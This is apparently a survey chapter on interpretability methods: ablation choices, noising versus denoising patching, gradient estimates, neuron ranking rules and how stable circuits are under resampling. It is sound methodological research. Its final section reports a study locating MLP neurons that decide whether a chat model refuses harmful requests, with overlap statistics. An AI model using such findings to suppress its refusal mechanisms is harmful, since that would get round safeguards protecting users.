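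Zero ablation can remove much more than mean ablation. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 4.9 and 5.1, with a mean of 5. Mean ablation removes only the small variation between prompts. Zero ablation also removes the constant 5, which later layers may depend on for every prompt.

A small recent experiment on Google's Gemma 2 2B language model shows how far the results can diverge. An independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 and chose a latent that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word. The researcher then ablated the layer's attention heads one at a time and measured the change in the latent's activation.

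| Head in layer 12 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 seems to drive the latent, and the researcher had half-drafted a write-up saying so. Under mean ablation, removing head 3 slightly increases the latent's activation, and head 2, which had almost no effect under zero ablation, has the largest effect. A bar chart of either column would look clear enough to support a conclusion, but the two charts would highlight different heads.

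The researcher warns that the experiment covers one model and one layer, and that the effect sizes come from a single run, but the qualitative result held for three autoencoders trained with different random seeds. All the test sequences were artificial, and the researcher did not try replacing a head's output with its output on another prompt. The mean-ablation result could mean either that many heads each contribute a little or that other heads take over when one is removed. The methods agreed in at least one case, where ablating head 6 lowered a different latent by about 30% under both.

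This experiment did not include single-neuron ablations, but the reason for the disagreement applies to them too. The two ablations are nearly the same for a neuron whose mean activation is close to zero, but they can differ greatly for one that is strongly active on every prompt. Listing each top neuron's mean activation beside its effect would show which entries are likely to depend on the choice of ablation.

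## Comparisons of rules for ranking neurons and other components

After choosing the prompts, the corruption and the output measure, a researcher still has to choose a quantity to rank the components by. It could be the noising effect, the denoising effect, a gradient estimate of either, or a quantity that needs no intervention, such as the difference in a neuron's activation between two kinds of text. Several studies have ranked the same components by more than one of these quantities, and the rankings often differ. The evidence on noising and denoising concerns attention heads, while some of the comparisons with intervention-free rules cover single neurons.

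### The exact difference between noising and denoising

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out how the noising and denoising effects of one component are related. Write a for the clean prompt and a′ for the corrupted one. M is the component under test, and M(a) and M(a′) are its activations on the two prompts. Y is the output measure, for example the logit difference. Patching involves four values of Y:

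- Y(a), from the ordinary clean run
- Y(a′), from the ordinary corrupted run
- Y(a′, M(a)), from the corrupted prompt with M's clean activation patched in
- Y(a, M(a′)), from the clean prompt with M's corrupted activation patched in

The two effects are then

denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Both are positive for a component that helps the model, because the noising effect here is the drop in the output. They differ by a third quantity, the interaction:

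noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

interaction = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

This follows from adding the interaction to the denoising effect. Y(a′, M(a)) and Y(a′) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave the noising effect. Since this is only algebra, it holds for neurons as well as attention heads.

The interaction is how much more M matters when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt than when it is processing the corrupted one. Three invented models show the two extremes and the case in between. In the AND model, the logit difference is 4 if both M and a second component carry clean information, and 0 otherwise. In the OR model, it is 4 if at least one of them does, and 0 otherwise. In the additive model, each component adds 2 if it carries clean information.

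| Model | Y(a) | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′) | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| OR | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Additive | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A denoising heatmap of the AND model would leave M blank, and so would a noising heatmap of the OR model.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues take their terms from causal mediation analysis, the statistical study of how a cause acts through intermediate variables. They call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect and the noising effect the natural indirect effect. Other authors call the denoising effect the natural indirect effect, so readers cannot tell which effect a figure shows if it is labeled only "indirect effect" in the caption.

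### How far the two rankings agree

To see how much the interaction matters in practice, Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched every attention head in several language models in both directions, without gradient estimates. They ranked the heads by signed mean effect in each direction, then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

| Task | Corruption | Model | Spearman correlation |
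|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word switched between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| John-and-Mary sentences | The two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| John-and-Mary sentences | All names replaced, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| John-and-Mary sentences | All names replaced, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

On the task of completing a span of years, the correlation was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and only 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

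Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain the pattern with an upper limit on the interaction. Information can reach later layers without passing through M, because the residual stream and the other heads in the layer carry it around M. They call this route the bypass, and prove that

|interaction| ≤ (size of the change in M's output) × (size of the change in the bypass) × (greatest curvature)

Curvature here means how sharply the output's response bends between the four runs. If the response is linear, the interaction is zero no matter how much the prompts differ. If the prompts are nearly the same, the first two factors are small.

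Similarity of meaning is hard to judge in advance, and counting changed words is a poor way to estimate it. The paper's appendix describes a version of the year task in which the corruption changes only the last two digits of the first year, yet the year task has one of the lowest correlations.

A single neuron changes the residual stream much less than an attention head does, so its interaction should usually be smaller in absolute terms. But its effect is smaller in roughly the same proportion, and a ranking depends on the size of the interaction relative to the effect. Neuron rankings could therefore differ from one another as much as head rankings do, although the published correlations cover only heads.

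Researchers often test patching methods on Tracr models, which are small transformers compiled from known programs. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found an interaction below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. A ranking rule can therefore do well on these models without being tested on cases where noising and denoising disagree.

### Why head 9.9 falls from first place to twelfth

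Earlier researchers had already worked out what many of the heads in GPT-2 small do on the John-and-Mary task, so we can see which components each ranking misses. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 prompt pairs and replaced all the names in the corrupted prompts. In the table, effects are changes in logit difference, ranked from most positive (1) to most negative (144).

| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Interaction | Noising effect (rank) |
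|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | −2.281 | +0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | −0.368 | +0.113 (20) |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repeated name | +0.020 (19) | +1.062 | +1.082 (2) |
| 8.6 | Steers name movers away from the repeated name | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | +1.214 (1) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

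Restoring head 9.9's clean activation in the corrupted run gives the correct name a large boost that nothing else in that run supplies. If a researcher instead corrupts head 9.9 in the clean run, the other heads still use information from the original sentence, and the logit difference falls by only 0.294.

The negative name mover, head 10.7, may be part of the reason. After Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated all three name movers, head 10.7 switched to helping the model, with a noising effect of +0.27. Damaging the name movers therefore also removes some of the opposition to them. Because Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the three together, it is unclear how much of head 9.9's own fall this explains.

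Backup heads explain less than their name suggests, because three of the four that behave like name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were working.

These differences would greatly change a heatmap. If each version used a symmetric linear colour scale that ran to its own largest absolute effect, head 9.9 would get 100% of full colour under denoising and 24% under noising, while head 8.6 would go from 1% to 97%. Head 9.6 would change hue. Under noising, it ranks third from last by signed effect but would rank ninth by absolute effect.

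Denoising puts the name movers first, but that does not make its ranking the true one, because it ranks most of the heads that help to detect the repeated name too low. The circuit has nine of these heads. Noising places all nine in its top 26, the size of the published circuit, while denoising places only head 5.5 there. The corrupted prompts contain no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads alone gives the later heads little information to use. Noising, in turn, gives lower ranks to the four backup heads that behave like name movers. They rank between 4th and 12th under denoising, but between 15th and 128th under noising.

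The choice of ranking rule depends on whether the researcher is testing for sufficiency or necessity. If the researcher does not specify which, a list of "the most important heads" has no single correct order.

High agreement between the two rankings does not mean that either is complete. When the corruption swaps the two names, the rankings have a correlation of 0.919, but the noising ranking omits all four of the circuit's induction heads. One of these, head 5.5, ranked second when the corruption replaced all the names. The swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so the induction heads behave much as they do on the original prompt, and patching them changes little.

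Ranking heads by their average effect also hides a lot of variation. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs was larger than the absolute mean.

Measuring the interaction takes two patched runs per component instead of one, plus the clean and corrupted runs that all components share. Vaidvanathan and colleagues plot each head as a dot, with its denoising effect on one axis and its noising effect on the other. Dots on the diagonal have no interaction. The same plot would suit neurons better than a coloured grid, because thousands of dots near zero can overlap without hiding the few that lie far from the diagonal.

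### What gradient estimates miss

Researchers often rank neurons by gradient estimates instead of measured effects. Kramár and colleagues compared the two in 2024, measuring noising effects and taking the gradients from the clean run. A component like head 9.9 would therefore rank low even if the estimate of its noising effect were perfect.

They traced the important components that attribution patching missed to two causes, and built a corrected version, AtP*, to deal with both.

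One cause is saturation in attention heads. An attention weight cannot exceed 1, and near that limit small changes in its inputs barely affect it. Suppose a weight is 0.999 in the clean run and would fall to 0.1 if the researcher patched the vector that determines it. When only one such vector changes, the weight follows an S-shaped curve whose slope at 0.999 is about 0.001. A linear estimate based on that slope predicts a fall of 0.009, about a hundredth of the actual fall of 0.899. AtP* calculates the new attention weight exactly and uses gradients only for the later steps.

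This correction does not apply to neurons. Kramár and colleagues take a neuron's value after its nonlinear function, so the estimate does not have to approximate that function. However, the later layers still respond nonlinearly to changes in that value.

The other cause, cancellation, does affect neurons. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01. That is a tenth of the true effect, and the neuron could drop thousands of places in the ranking.

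Kramár and colleagues found such cases in Pythia-12B on a prompt pair that asks for the country of Barcelona or Beijing. For two of the worst-ranked neurons that their correction recovered, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect. At a ratio of 12.2, an error of less than 10% in the indirect effect can reduce the estimated total to zero. A third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

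The correction for cancellation takes up to one extra backward pass per layer and helps most on single prompt pairs. Cancellation affects different neurons on different prompts, so averaging over many prompts removes much of the problem. A figure of estimates from one prompt pair is therefore more likely to omit an important neuron than a figure of estimates averaged over many pairs.

Kramár and colleagues also tried to bound the size of any missed effect. They patched random subsets of components and used the results to calculate an upper bound on the effect of each component whose estimate ranked outside the top 1,024. The method assumes that component effects roughly add up, so strong interactions could make the bound unreliable.

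### Estimates in two robot-control models

More recent evidence shows that estimates can work well in one model and fail in another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that take an instruction and camera images as input and output robot movements. They sampled 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and changed only the instruction, in five ways: synonyms, more general words, reversed directions, objects absent from the scene and an empty instruction.

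Wulff and Cangelosi estimated the effect of each layer's whole attention output on the error in the predicted movement, then measured a subset of these effects by actual patching. Besides the Spearman correlation, they report the Pearson correlation, which is high only if the values themselves lie close to a straight line.

| Model | Changes to the instruction | Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation |
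|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | All five kinds | 0.972 | 0.946 |
| π0.5 | All five kinds | 0.097 | 0.089 |
| π0.5 | All except reversed directions | 0.251 | 0.097 |

None of the correlations for π0.5 was statistically significant. The estimates were furthest off when a direction in the instruction was reversed, such as "left" changed to "right". The estimated effect was the largest positive one for any change to the instruction, but the effect measured by real patching was negative. At four layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were strongly negative. A diverging heatmap of the estimates would show those layers in the wrong hue.

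The correlation of 0.972 pools layers and kinds of change, so some of the agreement may arise because a drastic change to the instruction produces large values under both methods. A researcher who wants to rank layers for one kind of change would need the correlation within that kind.

The failure in π0.5 may be weak evidence about neurons, because replacing a layer's whole attention output is a large change, and Nanda had already suspected that straight-line estimates work less well for large components. But the components in GR00T N1.7 were equally large, so size alone cannot explain the difference between the two models. Researchers who rank neurons by estimates should therefore measure the real effects of a sample of neurons in the model they are studying, including some with low estimates.

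### Rankings that involve no intervention

It is cheaper still to rank neurons by how strongly their activations differ between two kinds of input, or by the size of their weights. The formula for attribution patching shows what these rules leave out. With w for an MLP neuron's column of W_out, the neuron's estimated effect is

Δa × (w · g)

where Δa is the change in activation between the two runs and g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the residual stream. A ranking by activation difference uses only Δa, and a ranking by the size of the output weights uses only the length of w. Both ignore g, which captures how the output responds to what the neuron adds.

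Suppose one neuron's activation changes by 3 and its w · g is 0.001, while another's changes by 0.2 and its w · g is 0.5. Their estimated effects are 0.003 and 0.1, so the second neuron's estimated effect is about 33 times as large even though the first neuron's activation changes 15 times as much.

### Encoded and used information

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) distinguishes the information a set of neurons encodes from the information the model uses. For example, a set of neurons encodes tense if another program can work out a word's tense from their activations. The model uses that information only if changing those activations changes the tense of the word it predicts.

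Their neurons are the 768 entries of the vector that represents each word after a layer of M-BERT, a multilingual language model. These entries are more like coordinates of the residual stream than hidden units of an MLP block. They also ran tests on XLM-R, a similar model.

They compared three rankings:

- **Classifier weights.** Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from all 768 activations, then rank the neurons by the size of their weights in the classifier.
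- **Gaussian selection.** Fit a classifier that assumes bell-shaped distributions, then repeatedly add the neuron that most improves its predictions.
- **Difference in means.** Average each neuron's activation for every value of the attribute, such as past and present tense, and rank by the absolute difference between the averages.

Neuron rankings are usually tested by training a classifier on only the top k neurons and measuring its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov ran this test on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, pairing each ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier. In some combinations, the Gaussian classifier did better with random neurons, or even with a reversed ranking, than the linear classifier did with the top neurons from its own ranking. In others, the opposite happened. High accuracy may therefore reflect a good classifier instead of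 a good ranking.

They then tested whether the model used the top neurons. They learned little from setting activations to zero, because they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without changing the output in most combinations. Instead, they shifted the top neurons' activations from the average for one value of the attribute towards the average for another, with larger multipliers for higher-ranked neurons.

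A shift counted as successful if it changed only the attribute, for example if "makes" became "made" rather than "prepared". The table gives the share of successful predictions in layer 12 at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping much, with the number of shifted neurons in brackets.

| Attribute | Classifier weights | Gaussian selection | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
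| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Gaussian selection often did best in the classifier test, especially with few neurons, but it did worst in this one. The difference in means usually trailed the other two rules in the classifier test, but it generally did best in this one, with far fewer neurons. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but that the two are not the same.

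The evidence that these rankings behave differently is solid, but the test favors ranking by difference in means. The test shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between its two averages, and this ranking selects the neurons where that difference is largest. It therefore moves the activations further than the other rankings do with the same number of neurons. A fairer test would shift every top-k set by the same total amount.

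The difference in means was also less selective. Shifting its top 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 made 49% of predictions wrong, but only 37% had the right word with the wrong gender. The other errors suggest that some of these neurons also carry other information. In XLM-R, classifier weights and the difference in means did about equally well.

### Standardised activation differences in GPT-2 medium

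Enkhbayar (2025), in *Atomic Literary Styling*, applied an activation-difference ranking to actual MLP neurons and then ablated the top ones. The study compared GPT-2 medium's activations on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with its activations on an imitation that GPT-4 had written. The ranking covered 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers and used the absolute value of Cohen's d:

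d = (mean activation on Melville − mean activation on the imitation) / pooled standard deviation

Of these neurons, 27,122 (83%) differed between the two texts at the 5% significance level. A test that most neurons pass is of little use for choosing among them. The segments of text were also not independent, because neighbouring ones overlapped, and the overlap may be greater than the paper states. Segments of 512 tokens that each share 128 with the next should yield roughly 50 segments from a 14,000-word story, but the paper reports 156.

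Enkhbayar set increasing numbers of the top neurons in layer 21 to zero, which should have made the model's writing less literary if those neurons produced literary style. Enkhbayar then scored the generated text on its short words, sentence length and commas. The score with no neurons set to zero was 0.793.

| Neurons set to zero | Change in style score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4% worse |
| 2 | Almost none |
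| 5 | 8.0% worse |
| 10 | 10.8% better |
| 20 | 14.0% better |
| 50 | 25.7% better |

With 50 neurons removed, the score reached 0.997. Enkhbayar takes this as evidence that neurons that respond to literary text may interfere with producing it.

The experiment is too weak to establish that. It used three prompts and randomly sampled continuations, so some of the swings may be chance. Damaged text with short words and many commas could also score well. A control that removed 50 random neurons from the same layer would show whether the ranking mattered. The paper also reports the ranking inconsistently, since the largest absolute d is about 1.4 in layer 18 in its text but 3.12 in layer 21 in its tables. The results do illustrate that a researcher cannot tell from a large activation difference what removing the neuron will do, or even in which direction the output will move.

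### Weight magnitude in image classifiers

Engineers have ranked weights by size for pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting its smallest weights. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether large weights are the important ones. Each "neuron" in their paper is a single weight, meaning one connection, whereas a neuron in the usual sense has many.

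Researchers trained three image classifiers, LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on two sets of photographs. They ranked the weights by absolute value and by how much accuracy fell when they set each weight to zero. At most about 25% of the weights in the top 10% of one ranking were also in the top 10% of the other. Unrelated rankings would share about 10%. The corresponding Jaccard similarities are 0.14 and 0.05.

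Some of the disagreement may be noise. Removing one weight from a large network barely changes its accuracy, so the ranking by accuracy is unreliable, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Even two noisy measurements of the same property would overlap poorly. Repeating the accuracy ranking on different test images would show how much overlap a researcher could expect at best.

The largest weights clearly matter as a group. When Chen and colleagues added the same small amount to each of the largest 10% of weights in ResNet-18, accuracy on one dataset fell by 45.2 percentage points, compared with 6.3 points for a random 10%. Dividing the weights instead widened the gap, to 79.3 points against 3.3, but division changes large weights more than small ones and so exaggerates their importance.

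When Chen and colleagues removed parts of the top 10% and retrained the ResNet models, only removing a narrow band around the top 0.1% caused damage that retraining could not repair. They do not estimate how much any of these results would vary between training runs.

In a language model, the size of a neuron's output weights would be an even less direct guide. A neuron with a long w has no effect on a patching figure if its activation is the same on both prompts, and little effect if w · g is close to zero. Weights also don't depend on the prompt, so a ranking by weight would list the same neurons for every task, including the John-and-Mary sentences and the Eiffel Tower.

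## Tests of whether a ranking survives new data and settings

Even with a fixed ranking rule, a ranking comes from only one set of prompts and settings. If another sample of similar prompts would put different components at the top, the figure describes the sample as much as the model. Stability tests repeat the ranking under changed conditions and count how many components keep their places.

### Resampling the prompts

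The bootstrap simulates a new sample of prompts without anyone having to write new ones. For a table of effects on 100 prompt pairs, it has four steps.

1. Draw 100 pairs from the table at random, with replacement, so that some pairs appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recompute every neuron's mean effect from the drawn pairs and rank the neurons again.
3. Note which neurons are in the top-k set.
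4. Repeat this 1,000 times, say, and report how often each neuron was in the set.

None of this needs another run of the model if the researcher has stored each neuron's effect on each prompt pair.

In the eight-neuron table, the top three by absolute mean are A, F and E. A acts on only four prompts, but its mean is 0.20 or more, far ahead of the rest, in about 91% of resamples. In about 1.7%, none of those four prompts is drawn and its mean is 0. E's third place is less secure, because its mean is 0.08 with a standard error of 0.02, while G's is 0.07 with a standard error of 0.01. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, G overtakes E in about a third of resamples. A column beside the list would show how often each neuron is selected across resamples.

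The bootstrap resamples only the original prompts. If a neuron acts on landmarks in France and the original 100 pairs include no French landmarks, no resample will include any.

### Why the leaders shrink on new prompts

A neuron's measured mean effect is its true mean effect plus a sampling error. Picking the neurons with the largest measured means favours those whose errors raised their means. New prompts bring new errors, which are as likely to lower a mean as to raise it, so the top-ranked neurons' measured effects shrink on average.

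Suppose none of the 3,072 neurons in one layer has a true effect, and each neuron's mean effect has a standard error of 0.01. The 50 neurons with the highest means will average about 0.025 on the prompts used to select them and about 0 on new prompts.

When some neurons do have true effects, the shrinkage is only partial. If the true effects follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ, and the errors follow one with standard deviation σ, then

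expected effect on new prompts = measured effect × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With τ = 0.02 and σ = 0.01, the factor is 0.8, so a measured effect of 0.10 would come out at 0.08 on average. Using four times as many prompts would halve σ and raise the factor to 0.94. Real sweeps usually have a few large effects and thousands near zero, so the effects that clearly lead the list probably shrink less than this formula predicts, and those near the bottom of the list probably shrink more.

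When neurons are chosen and measured on the same prompts, resampling those prompts does not remove the selection bias, because every resample comes from the data used to choose the neurons. The usual remedy is to choose the neurons on one half of the prompts and report their effects on the other half.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two random sets of k neurons from a pool of N share k² / N neurons on average. For two top-50 sets from 3,072 neurons, that is 2,500 / 3,072, or about 0.8. They would share four or more about 1% of the time. If the pool is all 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small, the average falls to 0.07.

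Papers often report Jaccard similarity instead of a count. Two sets of k neurons that share m have a similarity of

m / (2k − m)

so sharing 25 of 50 gives 0.33, and the chance level of 0.8 gives 0.008.

Two lists may overlap more than chance predicts only because some neurons react strongly to almost any change in a prompt and so appear on every list. A stricter test compares this overlap with each list's overlap with the top 50 neurons for an unrelated task. If the lists from two samples of landmark prompts share 30 neurons, but each also shares 28 with a list for arithmetic, they give little evidence about which neurons are specific to landmarks.

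### Circuit edges under resampled data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, applied the bootstrap to circuit edges. An edge is a connection that carries the output of one component, such as an attention head or a whole MLP block, to a later one. They count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The components do not include single neurons, so the results apply to neurons only by analogy.

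They scored the edges with gradient estimates, kept a small connected set as the circuit, and repeated this on 100 bootstrap samples for each task and model. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets of the same kind. The table gives the mean Jaccard similarity between pairs of circuits.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spans of years | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
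| Spans of years | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| John-and-Mary sentences | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| John-and-Mary sentences | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| John-and-Mary sentences | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
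| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |

The perfect score for GPT-2 small means little, because in a separate comparison of settings, almost every method produced a circuit of just one edge for that task and model.

The bootstrap average is 0.561, against 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. This order is surprising, since one would expect new wording to change a circuit more than redrawing the same prompts. Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than the individual edges are to sampling noise. Part of the gap may arise because a bootstrap sample of 100 prompts contains only about 63 different ones, which makes its averages noisier than those from 100 new prompts. The datasets may also differ in other ways, since the Llama-3.2-1B circuits for John-and-Mary sentences disagreed with the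 full model on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap but on only 15% with new datasets.

To find where the instability starts, they measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. When the effects were estimated with gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

An average can still be reliable with that much variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to a tenth of the mean, and an edge that scores twice the cut-off will rarely drop out. But edges near the cut-off will still move in and out of the selected set, and Jaccard similarity gives the loss of a marginal edge the same weight as the loss of the strongest one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge both this equal weighting and the possibility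 that a few borderline edges explain some of their results.

One tentative suggestion is to call a circuit stable if its mean similarity is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. At that threshold, a typical pair of resamples would share about 44 or 45 neurons from lists of 50.

### Circuit edges under changed settings

A ranking can also change while the prompts stay the same. Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of settings for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on spans of years. Three of these combinations show how a circuit can change in two steps.

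| Replacement activations | How scores are combined | Edges | Similarity to the 28-edge circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | Sum | 28 | 1 |
| From the corrupted prompt | Sum | 16 | 0.571 |
| From the corrupted prompt | Median | 10 | 0.086 |

The circuits with 10 and 28 edges have a similarity of 0.086, which means that they share three edges, or 30% of the smaller circuit. Even if the larger circuit contained all 10 edges, the similarity would be only 0.36. The 16-edge circuit has a similarity of 0.571 to the larger one, which equals 16 / 28, so the larger circuit contains all of its edges. Changing the replacement activations therefore only removed edges, while switching to the median also added seven.

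All three circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, so a researcher who checked only that error rate would have had no reason to prefer one.

This is close to the worst case in the paper. For GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary sentences, the same three combinations produced identical circuits of 20 edges. The effect of a setting depends on the model and task, so researchers have to check it each time.

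Méloux and colleagues also used many different settings to find 330 circuits in GPT-2 small for a task involving spans of years, and counted how often each edge was selected. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges were selected at all, and 94 of those appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. The most frequent edge, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5% of the circuits, but the fiftieth most frequent appeared in only 49.4%. A similar count for neurons would separate the few selected in nearly every analysis from those whose selection depends on one researcher's choices.

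### A more exact score and the problem of templates

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish three kinds of variance, again for edges. Resampling variance is how much the circuit changes when the researcher draws new prompts from the same source. Rephrasing variance is how much it changes when the prompts are reworded. Sample-wise variance is how much one fixed circuit's match to the full model varies between prompts; the circuit may match well on some and apparently badly on others.

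The CEAP method reduces resampling variance by correcting integrated gradients, a common gradient estimate. Integrated gradients moves the input from corrupted to clean in small steps, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in activation. CEAP instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step, then adds the products.

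Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 0.1 in the first of two steps and from 0.1 to 1 in the second, with gradients of 0.9 and 0.1. Integrated gradients multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. CEAP multiplies the change in each step by that step's gradient, which gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. CEAP's result is lower because most of the change came in the second step, when the output barely responded to the activation. The calculation works on one scalar activation at a time, so it would also work for neurons.

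Wu and colleagues prove that, when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches in the order of their true patching effects, while integrated gradients may not. To test stability on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as those from integrated gradients, or more.

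CEAP does not reduce the variance caused by rephrasing prompts. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, and the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. Circuits also differed by template on the other two tasks they tried.

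This seems to conflict with the average of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues report for paraphrases, but the two papers compare different things. Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over whole datasets, which can hide differences between templates if each dataset contains a similar mixture of them. They also did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts.

An ordinary bootstrap can also miss a ranking's dependence on the mix of prompt templates. If half of the prompts use one template and half another, nearly every resample has about the same mix, so the ranking can look stable even when it describes neither template well. A researcher can detect this by ranking the neurons separately for each template, or by resampling whole templates instead of single prompts.

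Wu and colleagues also tested whether templates share more of their circuits in models trained to have mostly zero weights. The overlap between templates rose as the weights became sparser. But on one of their datasets, the overlap between different tasks rose by a comparable amount, so they could not conclude that the model had merged its templates into one procedure.

They consider sample-wise variance largely harmless. For one prompt, their measure of mismatch was 0.267 with a 31-edge circuit but rose to about 80 when they added more edges. The extreme scores came mainly from dividing by a small gap, the same problem that inflated neuron A's normalised effects. The mismatch on those prompts tended to be smaller when they did not divide by the gap.

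### Different circuits, possibly the same computation

If two samples give different circuits, the model may be computing the answer in two ways, or the search may be returning different adequate descriptions of one computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The models had to copy from earlier in a sequence, predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C", for example. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

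Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits in different bands, with larger circuits for rare tokens. They then tested each circuit on the other bands. Edges found in only one band also helped on the others, and a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. The researchers could also exchange internal activations between bands. Comparing overlap alone would have suggested that the models process rare and common tokens differently. Repeated searches within a single band also gave different circuits, so some of the variation came from the search.

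A negative result like this is informative only if the test could have detected a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and one that required a memorised answer. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the test detected the difference. On the copying task, a circuit's accuracy advantage on its own band had to be at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study also did not look for specialisation inside components, so different neurons within the same MLP block may still handle rare and common tokens.

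Wu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from low overlap, that models use redundant procedures for different templates. Their evidence is mostly structural, but in one case a circuit found on one prompt, meant to encourage plural verbs, encouraged singular verbs on another. Both papers could be right, because a new template changes a prompt far more than rarer tokens do. Either way, low overlap between two neuron lists shows that the list is not reproducible. To show that the model uses different neurons for the two sets of prompts, a researcher would also need to test each list on the other set.

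### Neuron lists under different input changes

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) report overlap figures for MLP neurons. They looked for neurons that affect whether a chat model begins its reply by refusing a harmful request. Each neuron's score is the product of how strongly its output weights favour refusal words over compliance words and how much its activation changes when the prompt changes. This score is closer to a simplified gradient estimate than to a patching effect.

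The researchers altered the prompts by scrambling letters in key words, removing those words, or using topic-matched prompts. They also varied the prompts and the words that counted as refusing or complying. The table compares the resulting top-50 lists, with percentages converted to counts.

| Comparison | Shared neurons out of 50 | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two random halves of the prompts | 47 | 0.89 |
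| Scrambled letters and topic-matched prompts | 36 | 0.56 |
| Scrambled letters and removed key words | 32 | 0.47 |
| Topic-matched prompts and removed key words | 31 | 0.45 |
| General harmful prompts and prompts about suicide | 33 | 0.49 |
| Five compliance words and two | 39–43 | 0.64–0.75 |
| One refusal word and three | 27 | 0.37 |
| One refusal word and a different one | 15 | 0.18 |

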